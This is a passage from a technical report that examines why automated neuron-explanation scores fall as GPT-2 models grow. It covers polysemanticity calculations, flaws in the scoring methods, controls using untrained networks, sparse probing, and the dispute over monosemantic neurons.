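But this explanation holds only if neurons become harder to explain as the number of preceding layers grows. If relative depth matters instead, so that the first quarter of any network averages 0.30 and the rest 0.10, all three models average 0.15. Adding layers then doesn't change the average, because a larger model has more early and late layers in the same proportion. Testing OpenAI's suggestion therefore requires comparing models both at the same layer number and at the same relative depth. If a larger model scores lower in both comparisons,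 its additional layers cannot be the whole reason.

The difficulty of late layers would also still need an explanation. Early neurons in a language model are close to the words themselves, which already mean something to people, so a list of words often describes them well. Late neurons are closer to the model's prediction of the next token. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. This neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The method describes neurons only by the text that activates them, so a neuron with a simple effect on the output could get a poor explanation if its inputs have little visible in common.

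Some evidence suggests that the decline with depth is not specific to GPT-2 XL or to neurons. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study by Singh, Hsu and colleagues that used another automatic method to explain learned dictionary features in BERT, an older language model. These features, which are forerunners of SAE features, also scored worse in later layers. If the dictionary separated concepts reasonably well, the mixing of concepts cannot be the only reason that late layers are hard to explain.

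### Several concepts in one neuron

OpenAI also names polysemanticity as a limitation, and superposition could produce the trend with model size if larger models represent more concepts per neuron. A simple calculation, made for this report and not taken from Bills and colleagues, can estimate how much this would lower the score.

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 whenever any of *k* concepts is present and 0 otherwise. Each concept appears on a share *p* of tokens, and no two appear on the same token. The explanation correctly names one of the concepts, and the simulator predicts 1 for that concept and 0 everywhere else. The quantities needed for the correlation are:

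variance of the real activations = kp(1 − kp)

variance of the predictions = p(1 − p)

covariance = p − kp² = p(1 − kp)

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

score = √[(1 − kp) / (k(1 − p))]

When the concepts are rare, *p* is close to zero and the score is about 1/√k, because the explanation accounts for 1/*k* of the variation and the correlation is the square root of that share. The score is 0.71 for two concepts, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five.

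A neuron that responds equally to retail, volcanoes, chess, Portuguese and knitting would thus score 0.45 with the explanation "words related to retail", even though a person could easily name all five concepts. If a typical neuron responded to four such concepts in a smaller model and nine in a larger one, the score would fall from 0.50 to 0.33, but the concepts would be just as easy to understand.

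The loss is much smaller when one concept dominates. If the neuron outputs 1 for retail and 0.3 for each of the other four, the explanation accounts for 1/(1 + 4 × 0.09), or about 74 per cent, of the variation. The score is then 0.86. A neuron can therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold of 0.8 while responding to five unrelated things, so a high score does not prove that a neuron is monosemantic.

A low score also does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic. If a neuron responds to one rare concept and the explanation covers that concept and another equally rare one, the same calculation applies with the real and predicted activations swapped, and the score is again 0.71. Overly broad explanations did occur in practice, and the paper credits Leo Gao, one of its authors, with noticing them first.

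Polysemanticity alone could explain the low average scores only if it were extreme. The average neuron in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL scored 0.147. By the formula, a neuron would need about 46 equally strong concepts to score that low on a long random text. With ten scoring excerpts, it would need only about 14, assuming that each of the five top excerpts shows one concept at random and that a set without the named concept counts as zero. Either number is possible in a model that uses superposition heavily, but the true number could be much smaller because mistakes by the explainer and the simulator also lower the score.

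### Few excerpts and short explanations

The explanation in this example is poor only because it names just one concept. If it named *m* of the *k* concepts, the score would be √(m/k), so naming all five would give a perfect score. But GPT-4 can only name concepts that appear in the five excerpts it is given.

The table gives the expected scores on a long random text, assuming that each of the five excerpts shows one of the neuron's concepts, chosen at random.

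| Concepts | Score if the explanation names one | Average number of concepts seen in five excerpts | Score if the explanation names all it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 3.4 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 4.1 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.47 |

For a neuron with two concepts, five excerpts are nearly always enough to show both, so a low score means that the explainer failed to mention something it saw. With 20 concepts, even a perfect explainer cannot reach 0.5. Assuming that all concepts activate the neuron equally strongly also favors the explainer. If retail activates the neuron slightly more strongly than the other concepts, and is common enough, all five excerpts will be about retail and the explainer will see no evidence of the others. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites further work showing that explanations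 based only on the highest activations are not robust and are easy to manipulate.

Showing GPT-4 more excerpts would help only if it could also write longer explanations. OpenAI asked for short ones and notes that some neurons may be impossible to describe succinctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* reproduces a typical explanation, which mentions "movies, characters, and entertainment". A phrase this short can cover two or three related ideas but hardly ten unrelated ones.

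*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of image networks, notes that an explanation combining several concepts is typically more accurate but harder to understand. With enough clauses, a description could predict almost any neuron's activations and still give the reader little idea of what the neuron does. It is therefore reasonable for a readability test to limit length, but the score then measures how well a short phrase can describe the neuron.

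Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that explanations written in a single pass work poorly for neurons that respond to several concepts. To separate the concepts, they break a neuron's activations into components and group these by meaning before describing them. Bills and colleagues used a more limited approach. They had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its explanation, then revise it after they measured the neuron's activations on those examples, which raised the scores.

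### Rarer concepts

A neuron in a larger model could score lower even if it responded to only one concept, because that concept might be rarer in text.

The method searches only about 3.8 million tokens for examples. A concept that appears once in a million tokens will turn up about four times, which is fewer than the five excerpts the explainer uses. Scoring requires new text, so a concept must appear roughly ten times, or once in every 384,000 tokens, to supply top excerpts for both steps. If a concept is rarer, some of the top excerpts will show only weak and perhaps accidental activations. The explainer will include these in the pattern it describes, and so will either miss the real concept or describe it too broadly.

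A simple remedy is to search more text as the model grows. If scores then recovered, rarity would have caused the drop, and the neurons would have been interpretable all along.

Rarity can also affect interpretability through superposition, since rare concepts were the ones that shared neurons in the toy models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of both monosemantic neurons and superposition in real language models. If the additional concepts in a larger model are mostly rare ones that share neurons, a larger sample of text would reveal the mix of concepts in those neurons but would not remove it.

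### The same explainer for every model

Bills and colleagues used the same explainer, GPT-4, for small and large subject models. If larger models learn subtler concepts, GPT-4 may fail to recognize them, or people may have no words for them, as OpenAI suggests. Scores would then fall because the explainer and simulator did not improve along with the subject model.

Stronger explainers got higher scores, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the explainer is not the main obstacle for GPT-2 XL. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers, using the original instructions and several simpler versions. The version that did best with GPT-3.5, called Summary, shows the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens.

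| Explainer | Instructions | Random neurons | Neurons that originally scored above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | original | 0.096 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4 | original | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4 | Summary | 0.124 | 0.225 |

With the simpler instructions, GPT-3.5 did as well as GPT-4 on random neurons. GPT-4's average score stayed between 0.119 and 0.124 across all five sets of instructions. On the more readable neurons, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5, although the two explained different samples of neurons. If the explainer was missing concepts because it lacked ability, switching to a much stronger model should have improved the scores more.

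The simulator may be a tighter limit, because the same GPT-3.5 model predicted activations for all of these scores. Bills and colleagues found that larger simulators did better, but even the best did not match people. Simulator errors probably matter most for neurons that depend on context, because predicting their activations requires judging whether a whole passage fits the description. If such neurons are more common in larger models, using the same simulator for every model would give larger models lower scores even if every explanation were right.

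These comparisons all use one subject model, so they cannot show whether GPT-4 falls further behind as the subject model grows. A direct test would score subject models of several sizes with several explainers and simulators. If the trend with model size came from weak explainers and simulators, it should flatten as they improve.

Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a neuron is unintelligible. Five of the researchers rated how well explanations for the more readable neurons matched the neurons' actual activation patterns. Explanations GPT-4 wrote with the original instructions averaged 4.4 out of 5, although explanations of the same kind had an average simulation score of only 0.23. But Huang and colleagues found that even explanations scoring above 0.8 led to many wrong predictions on sentences written to test them.

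### Searching for better directions

If neurons score low because they respond to several concepts, other directions in the same layer should score higher. Bills and colleagues tested this in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. A direction's activation is a weighted sum of the layer's neuron activations, so they could explain and score directions with the same method they used for neurons.

The procedure started from a random direction, which GPT-4 explained and whose activations it then simulated. Next, the procedure held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction's weights to increase the correlation between its real activations and the simulated ones. This step is ordinary optimization, because the correlation changes smoothly with the weights. Different text excerpts activated the adjusted direction most strongly, so GPT-4 wrote a new explanation and the cycle repeated.

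The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, and scored higher than about 98.5 per cent of the neurons that the original method had explained. Layer 10 therefore contains directions that GPT-4 can describe in a short phrase and simulate fairly well, even though it does badly on most of the layer's neurons. Since the directions scored well despite short explanations and an imperfect simulator, the choice of unit must account for a good part of the neurons' low scores.

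The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the search adjusted 6,400 weights to maximize the score, while the neurons were whatever training had produced. Directions selected for a high score will beat unselected neurons on that score. The model may also make little use of some of these directions, since the search optimizes for a match with an English phrase, not for an effect on the output. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how much of the 0.718 comes from optimizing the directions.

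In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found that single units matched human concepts far more often than random directions did. That result is compatible with this one, because neurons can be more interpretable than random directions and still much less interpretable than directions chosen for interpretability.

The search covered a single layer of one model, so it provides little evidence about why neuron scores fall as models grow. If they fall mainly because each neuron responds to more concepts, the best directions should score about as well in a large model as in a small one. If the best directions also score lower in the large model, its concepts may be harder to describe, or the explainer and simulator may no longer be good enough.

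## Whether explanation scores measure how readable a neuron is

Larger GPT-2 models have lower explanation scores, but this is evidence about readability only if the scores measure it. A wrong explanation might score well, and a neuron that a person could easily describe might score badly. If either error becomes more or less common as models grow, it could create a false trend or hide a real one. The language models in the studies below have between 70 million and 9 billion parameters, and the two image networks have fewer than 100 million, so all are small by 2026 standards.

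### Errors in the best-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues checked 300 explanations, drawn at random from about 1,700 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. For the explanation "days of the week", for example, GPT-3.5 listed words that fit and wrote a sentence around each, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the explanation. The researchers checked this material by hand and removed mistakes.

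On average, the neurons activated on 64 per cent of the words their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50 per cent of the words that activated the neurons. Explanations with higher scores did no better on this test (the correlation was −0.1), but all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

The "days of the week" neuron also activated consistently for "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it did not activate for days that did not follow "on". The explanation omits this pattern, though a person could probably describe it. Another neuron, supposedly for "small or minor changes", activated about as strongly for words such as "major" and "drastic". Most of the unexpected activations, however, were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

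The test is strict in one way, because it counts any activation above zero. An explanation that correctly describes a neuron's strong responses loses credit for every weak response it leaves out. A higher threshold might therefore raise the 50 per cent figure, but it could only lower the 64 per cent figure.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses. GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The capital of Canada is". The researchers replaced some neurons' activations with the values they take when the sentence names a different country, and checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital. They ran similar tests for several common concepts, which cover about 27 per cent of all the explanations, and for each concept they started with the neurons whose explanations scored best. This changed the answers about as often as replacing random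 neurons' activations did, except for neurons explained as responding to numbers, which changed them somewhat more often.

A neuron can be readable without mattering much on its own, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. But neurons chosen by measuring their activation on the concept's words had far larger effects than neurons chosen by their explanations. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. The layer therefore had neurons that carried the concept, but the explanations were a poor guide to finding them.

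### Broad explanations and rare concepts

An explanation can score well despite such errors because the scoring text rarely contains the words that would reveal them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". All five top excerpts contain "2000", so the predictions are perfect unless one of the five random excerpts contains "2001".

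Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring methods for weaknesses of this kind. They started with correct labels for the inputs that contain a neuron's concept, then either removed half of these labels at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, or added an equal number of wrong ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases.

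Only five methods passed, including the ordinary correlation over randomly chosen inputs, which fell for more than 99 per cent of neurons in both tests. When half the inputs came from the top of the neuron's range, as in the top-and-random scores for GPT-2 XL, the correlation fell for 88 per cent of neurons after the researchers removed labels but for only 60 per cent after they added wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to rare activations. Nearly every method detected the added labels when a neuron activated on more than a tenth of inputs, but the failing methods stopped detecting them as activations became rarer.

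The table applies this to the "2000" neuron. The calculation, made for this report, assumes that "2000" and "2001" are equally common, that the neuron responds equally to every "2000", and that no top excerpt contains "2001". The random excerpts total 320 tokens.

| How often "2001" appears | Correlation over all text | Chance that the scoring text misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| once in 1,000 tokens | 0.71 | 73% |
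| once in 10,000 tokens | 0.71 | 97% |
| once in 100,000 tokens | 0.71 | 99.7% |

If larger models have neurons for rarer concepts, this flaw would leave more of their overly broad explanations undetected, so the scores would understate any decline in readability.

Top-and-random scoring can also have the opposite effect. If each explanation names only one of a neuron's concepts, it can exaggerate a decline in scores caused by more concepts per neuron. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation for such neurons, the expected score with two concepts is 0.71 on a long random text and 0.68 on ten top-and-random excerpts. With 14 concepts, the expected scores are 0.27 and 0.15. The second is much lower because the five top excerpts often contain no example of the named concept. Finding out which effect is larger in the GPT-2 models would require scoring the same explanations on much more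 random text.

The forced-choice task with images has a similar weakness. A participant who thinks a dog unit responds to all animals will still choose correctly between a terrier and a bowl of soup. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the task close to a measure called AUC, which also failed the test with added labels.

### Similar scores from untrained networks

Scoring by simulation takes a lot of computation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced less demanding tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, a language model is given an explanation and several excerpts and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. For a feature that responds to shops, "retailer" would be a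 correct mark and "told" an incorrect one. People also rated how well 81 explanations fit excerpts of text. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used fuzzing to test whether high scores depend on anything a network has learned. They trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the normal trained model. Others had random weights, either those from before training or new ones with the same mean and spread as the trained weights. As a control, they also fed the trained model new random numbers in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation. They used Llama-3.1-70B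 to explain and score 100 features from each SAE.

The control scored near chance, but the networks with random weights often scored about as well as the trained ones. In Heap and colleagues' curves, the gap between trained and random networks narrows as the networks get larger. The random networks scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, but their scores were indistinguishable from those of the trained networks at 410 million, and the curves overlap at 6.9 billion.

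Scores also rose with model size in every version except the control. In the random networks, the rise can't come from better concepts, because these networks have learned nothing from text except the representations of individual words that some versions kept from training. Heap and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from the size of the SAEs. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its layer had dimensions, so the SAEs grew from about 33,000 features in the smallest model to about 262,000 in the largest. With more features, each one can be more specific, which makes it easier to recognize from a description. Someone who scored only the trained models could have concluded that larger models learn more readable features.

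This artifact can't explain the GPT-2 result, which concerns neurons and is in the opposite direction. But the same control would be useful for GPT-2, because if scores also fell with size in models with random weights, the cause would be the architecture or the scoring method rather than what the larger models had learned.

Some interpretability researchers replied that the scoring pipeline explains part of the result. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can find features that respond to a single word. These features are the easiest to explain and score. The examples Heap and colleagues print from random versions of the largest model fit this account, with features for "papers", "small" and "tasks".

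Their own measurements support it too. They calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only the trained version had features that responded to many different tokens and still scored well, so it had learned something that the average score did not reflect.

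Average explanation scores favor neurons that respond to single words. If a larger model's neurons depend more on context, its average score could fall even if a person could describe many of them in one sentence. The highest-scoring neurons in GPT-2 XL are mostly in its first few layers, close to the input words, which is consistent with this bias.

### Scoring without the explanation

If a rule can score well without using an explanation, a similar score from a language model is weak evidence that the explanation is good. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such rules in public scoring data. For GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. On a sample of 400 neurons, Chen tested a rule that predicts an activation of 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest. Its predictions had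 an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule. But the result shows that a simulator can gain credit by recognizing which excerpts are active overall, without knowing which tokens matter. Chen separates the two contributions:

score = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

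Here r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations within excerpts, and r_b is the correlation between their excerpt averages. η² is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A prediction that is constant within each excerpt can score at most η, which averaged 0.288 in this sample.

η depends on the neuron and the choice of text, not on the explanation. If activations in larger models were less concentrated in a few excerpts, η would fall, and scores could fall with it even if the explanations were equally good. The effect is probably small for GPT-4's scores. Its average r_w was 0.143 and its average η̂ was 0.296, so the within-excerpt part accounts for roughly 0.13 of the total 0.160. A change in η could therefore remove only about 0.03 at this level, though it might matter more in smaller models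 if their activations are much more concentrated.

Fuzzing data contain stronger shortcuts. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, stores fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small in which 91 per cent of the activating excerpts have their strongest activation exactly in the middle. Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. It reached an accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features, averaged over activating and non-activating excerpts, while the language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838. The website does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on non-activating excerpts were instead in random places, the rule would score 0.880 and would not reliably beat the models.

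The language models seem to have made little use of this shortcut, since they usually answered correctly in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Current versions of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released for these tests, leave a similar clue in the position of the marks. Heap and colleagues based their scoring on delphi, but their control went through the same procedure and scored near chance, so the marks alone can't have produced the random networks' high scores.

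Chen also removed the position clue by cutting excerpts at random places. On these excerpts, a commercial scoring model called Jev averaged 0.331 across 49 features with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. It had scored 0.478 on the original excerpts, but those were also shorter and included a larger share of activating text. Features that scored well on one set mostly scored well on the other (rank correlation 0.73). Explanation scores therefore depend on the explanation, but their level also depends on how the excerpts were cut. A trend across studies that used different software could come entirely from such differences. Using the same procedure for every model is safer, though Chen did not test models of different sizes.

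### Better explainers

A low score may also reflect a poor explainer. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. An explainer proposed five descriptions for one neuron in the model's last layer. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, which on its own would have made the neuron seem unreadable, but a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

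The researchers, from the research organization Transluce, used this variation to train a better explainer. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and used a simulator to choose the best one, separately for positive and negative activations. They then trained GPT-4o-mini to produce the chosen descriptions. The trained version wrote 25 descriptions for each of the model's 458,752 neurons, again separately for positive and negative activations, and the researchers kept the best.

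They compared these descriptions with a human expert's on 100 neurons. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55 with a simulator they had trained for the task, and 0.38 and 0.34 with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B as simulator. The expert, one of the researchers, could revise descriptions to raise their scores, but tried only about three per neuron. The automated descriptions may therefore have scored higher partly because the machine had 25 attempts.

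The trained explainer also did better than the original GPT-4o-mini, which needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the trained version's results with 50. GPT-4o-mini is a small, cheap model, so the comparison does not show whether the trained explainer would beat GPT-4.

Scores cluster near or above 0.5 in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B and near zero in GPT-2 XL. This doesn't mean that the larger model's neurons are easier to read, because the methods used for Llama tend to raise the score. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 top excerpts and five random ones, whereas OpenAI used five of each. Choi and colleagues also used a trained simulator, chose the best of many attempts, and let each description cover only one sign of the neuron's activation.

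The pattern across layers is more informative because every layer went through the same procedure. Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, and the untrained GPT-4o-mini produced a similar curve. Language models evidently do not follow a general rule that later layers are harder to explain, which OpenAI had suggested as the reason larger models score lower. It may still be true of GPT-2 XL.

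Using a more capable model to write explanations does not always raise scores much. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored only slightly higher than Llama-3.1-70B's, and that both scored about as well as a person's. They had developed their instructions with the Llama model, which may have lowered Claude's scores.

None of these studies uses a stronger explainer to repeat OpenAI's comparison of subject models of different sizes. Choi and colleagues explained the neurons of one model, and the two models Paulo and colleagues studied, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, are almost the same size. Their results show that a better explainer can raise scores a good deal, but they don't show whether it would raise them more for large models than for small ones.

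### How the explainer changes a comparison of networks

A study of two image networks shows how much the choice of explainer can matter. Earlier crowdsourced tests mostly asked people whether an explanation fits the images that activate a neuron most, which can't reveal whether the explanation is too broad or misses the neuron's weaker responses. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead had people mark which images contained the concept, and used this to estimate the correlation between an explanation and a neuron's activations over all 50,000 images in a standard test set. By choosing the most informative images and correcting statistically for people's mistakes, the researchers needed only 90 images per explanation and spent $720 in total. They estimate that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000.

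The study tested five explanation methods on 100 neurons each from ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. The "combined" columns show results that combine people's answers with an image-and-text model's guesses to reduce errors.

| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ViT-B/16, people only | ResNet-50, combined | ViT-B/16, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
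| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.186 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.152 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.166 | 0.090 |

Even the best explanations predict only a small part of the neurons' behavior. Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a language model to describe a neuron's top images, makes the larger network look much less readable. With Linear Explanations, which fits the whole range of activations, the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and it reverses when the researchers combine people's answers with the model's guesses. A study that used only one of these methods could find that readability declines with size or that there is no difference.

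Labelling errors can also make scores decline as networks grow. In a trial run, people labelled about 13 per cent of images wrongly. At that error rate, even a perfect explanation would correlate with one person's labels at only about 0.21 if its concept appeared in one image in 100, and 0.07 if it appeared in one in 1,000. Oikarinen and colleagues used two raters and a statistical correction to reduce this problem, but probably did not eliminate it. If larger networks have neurons for rarer concepts, those neurons would score lower even if every explanation were right.

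### Units that are easier to describe by their effects

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is easier to describe by its effect on the output than by its inputs. It makes the model produce words related to reputation, but many different passages can precede such words, and the feature scored only 0.6 on detection.

They therefore also scored descriptions of how features affect the model's output. They increased a feature's activation, collected the text the model produced, and measured how much that text raised the probability another language model assigned to the description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that look unreadable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe.

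Paulo and colleagues expect a unit's inputs to become harder to describe as models become more capable, because the description has to approximate everything the model computes before that unit. The unit's effect on the output might stay simple. Input-based scores would then fall with model size even if people could still say what the units do.

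## Concept neurons and learned features in language models of different sizes

To compute explanation scores, researchers start from a neuron, but they can also start from a concept, such as French text, and look for the neurons that represent it. This second method finds the best neuron for each concept rather than describing a typical neuron, so its results can improve with model size even while average explanation scores fall. Apart from GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, the language models in this section have between 70 million and 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

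### Probes that can use only a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to detect more than 100 concepts from a model's neuron activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, while a *sparse probe* can use at most *k* of them. With *k* = 1, it uses only the neuron that best separates text with the concept from text without it. If one neuron does nearly as well as 256, the concept is concentrated in that neuron. If accuracy falls steadily as *k* shrinks, the concept is either spread over several neurons or a combination of simpler concepts that each have their own neuron.

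The researchers scored each probe by combining its precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) and its recall (the share of the concept's occurrences that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are French, and a neuron is active on 120 passages, 90 of them French. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.82. Low precision suggests that the neuron responds to a broader concept, or to other things as well. Low recall suggests that it responds to a narrower concept, such as French nouns.

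Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them can be attributed to size more confidently than in the comparisons of vision models, although width and depth still vary together. On average, larger models represented concepts in fewer neurons, but this depended on the kind of concept.

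| Concepts | Change from small to large models | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Programming languages; facts about people, such as their occupation | More concentrated | Only larger models learn them well enough to give them a neuron |
| Parts of speech; compound words | Little change | Even small models have already learned them |
| Some simple properties of the text | Less concentrated | One broad neuron gives way to several narrow ones |

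The researchers illustrate splitting with text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all such text, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Probing would then show the concept to be less concentrated, although each of the new neurons might be easier to describe than the old one. This is a conjecture, which the researchers propose testing by checking whether a few narrow neurons together predict the activation of a broad one.

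The greater concentration also does not mean that a typical neuron has become more readable. The largest Pythia model has 524,288 neurons and the smallest has 12,288, so a probe has about 43 times as many to choose from. Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes on new text, which removes chance matches, but a larger pool is still more likely to contain one very good neuron, even if most of the others are as mixed as before.

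### Neurons for French and neurons for "social security"

The clearest single neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found respond to the context of a whole passage. They include neurons for French text, US patent documents and the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on it only in Go code. These context neurons are mostly in the middle layers.

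The results were different in early layers, where the researchers probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each compound, they found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from phrases containing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, as expected under superposition.

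A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic, because the score depends on which negative examples the test data includes. Even the French neuron is active on some French names in English text. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

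Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron's activation to zero to see how much the models depended on it. Prediction error on French text rose by an average of 8 per cent in the smallest model but only 0.2 per cent in the largest. This 40-fold drop is about what one would expect if each neuron contributes proportionally less in a larger model, since the largest model has 43 times as many neurons. Its French neuron could still be just as monosemantic as the smallest model's.

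### The dispute over monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, interpret this kind of result differently. They propose that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and that suppressing such neurons during training should therefore help. Their main evidence from language models is a similar experiment on three Pythia models, in which switching off a French neuron did less damage in larger models. They also cite *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, but its overall result fits their hypothesis poorly because concepts became more concentrated on average as models grew. In their own experiment, the French neurons remained specific to French in all three models even though removing one had less effect in larger models, and Wang and colleagues did not count the monosemantic neurons in each model.

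Their training method needs a measure that works without labelled concepts. For each input, they take the squared distance between a neuron's activation *z* and its average, and divide by the neuron's variance:

φ = (z − average of z)² / variance of z

The measure φ is based on the idea that a monosemantic neuron is inactive most of the time and far from its average when its concept appears. But φ does not depend on what the activating inputs have in common. If a neuron outputs 1 on a share *q* of inputs and 0 on the rest, then φ = (1 − q)/q when it is active. A neuron for one concept that appears in 1 per cent of inputs scores 99, and so does a neuron for five unrelated concepts that each appear in 0.2 per cent. A neuron for a single concept that appears in 10 per cent of inputs scores only 9. The measure therefore reflects how rarely a neuron is active, which may have little to do with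 how many concepts it responds to.

During training, the method finds the neuron with the highest φ and passes its average value to the next layer in place of its real activation, so later layers learn not to depend on the neuron. Wang and colleagues noticed that this alone can cause earlier layers to increase the neuron's real activation. For example, if the average is 1 and the real activation is 7, training may raise the activation to 8 to compensate for the missing signal. They therefore reverse the sign of the correction, which lowers the activation to 6.

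The gains were small. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the average score of the language model BERT rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuned settings. The table shows the accuracy of three image networks on ImageNet, without tuning. The simpler version is the one that pushes activations up.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Simpler version | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
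| 28 million | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| 50 million | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| 88 million | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |

Wang and colleagues report that their improvements are statistically significant. But in their check on the largest of these networks, the simpler version raised φ and the reversed one lowered it. The two versions' accuracies never differ by more than 0.1 points. The benefit in the image networks may therefore come mostly from forcing the network not to rely on any one neuron, regardless of whether monosemanticity rises or falls. The gain did not increase with network size, although these networks are too small and too similar to test that properly.

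Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, contest both parts of the hypothesis. To compare models, they multiply the size of a neuron's incoming weights by its bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its input. The measure comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A neuron that has to detect one of many closely packed directions needs large weights to respond to it and a strongly negative bias to stay silent for the neighboring ones. In an idealized case with *n* mutually exclusive concepts packed into two dimensions,

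weight size × bias = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

This gives 0 for four concepts, −0.45 for five and −4.2 for ten, so a lower value suggests more superposition.

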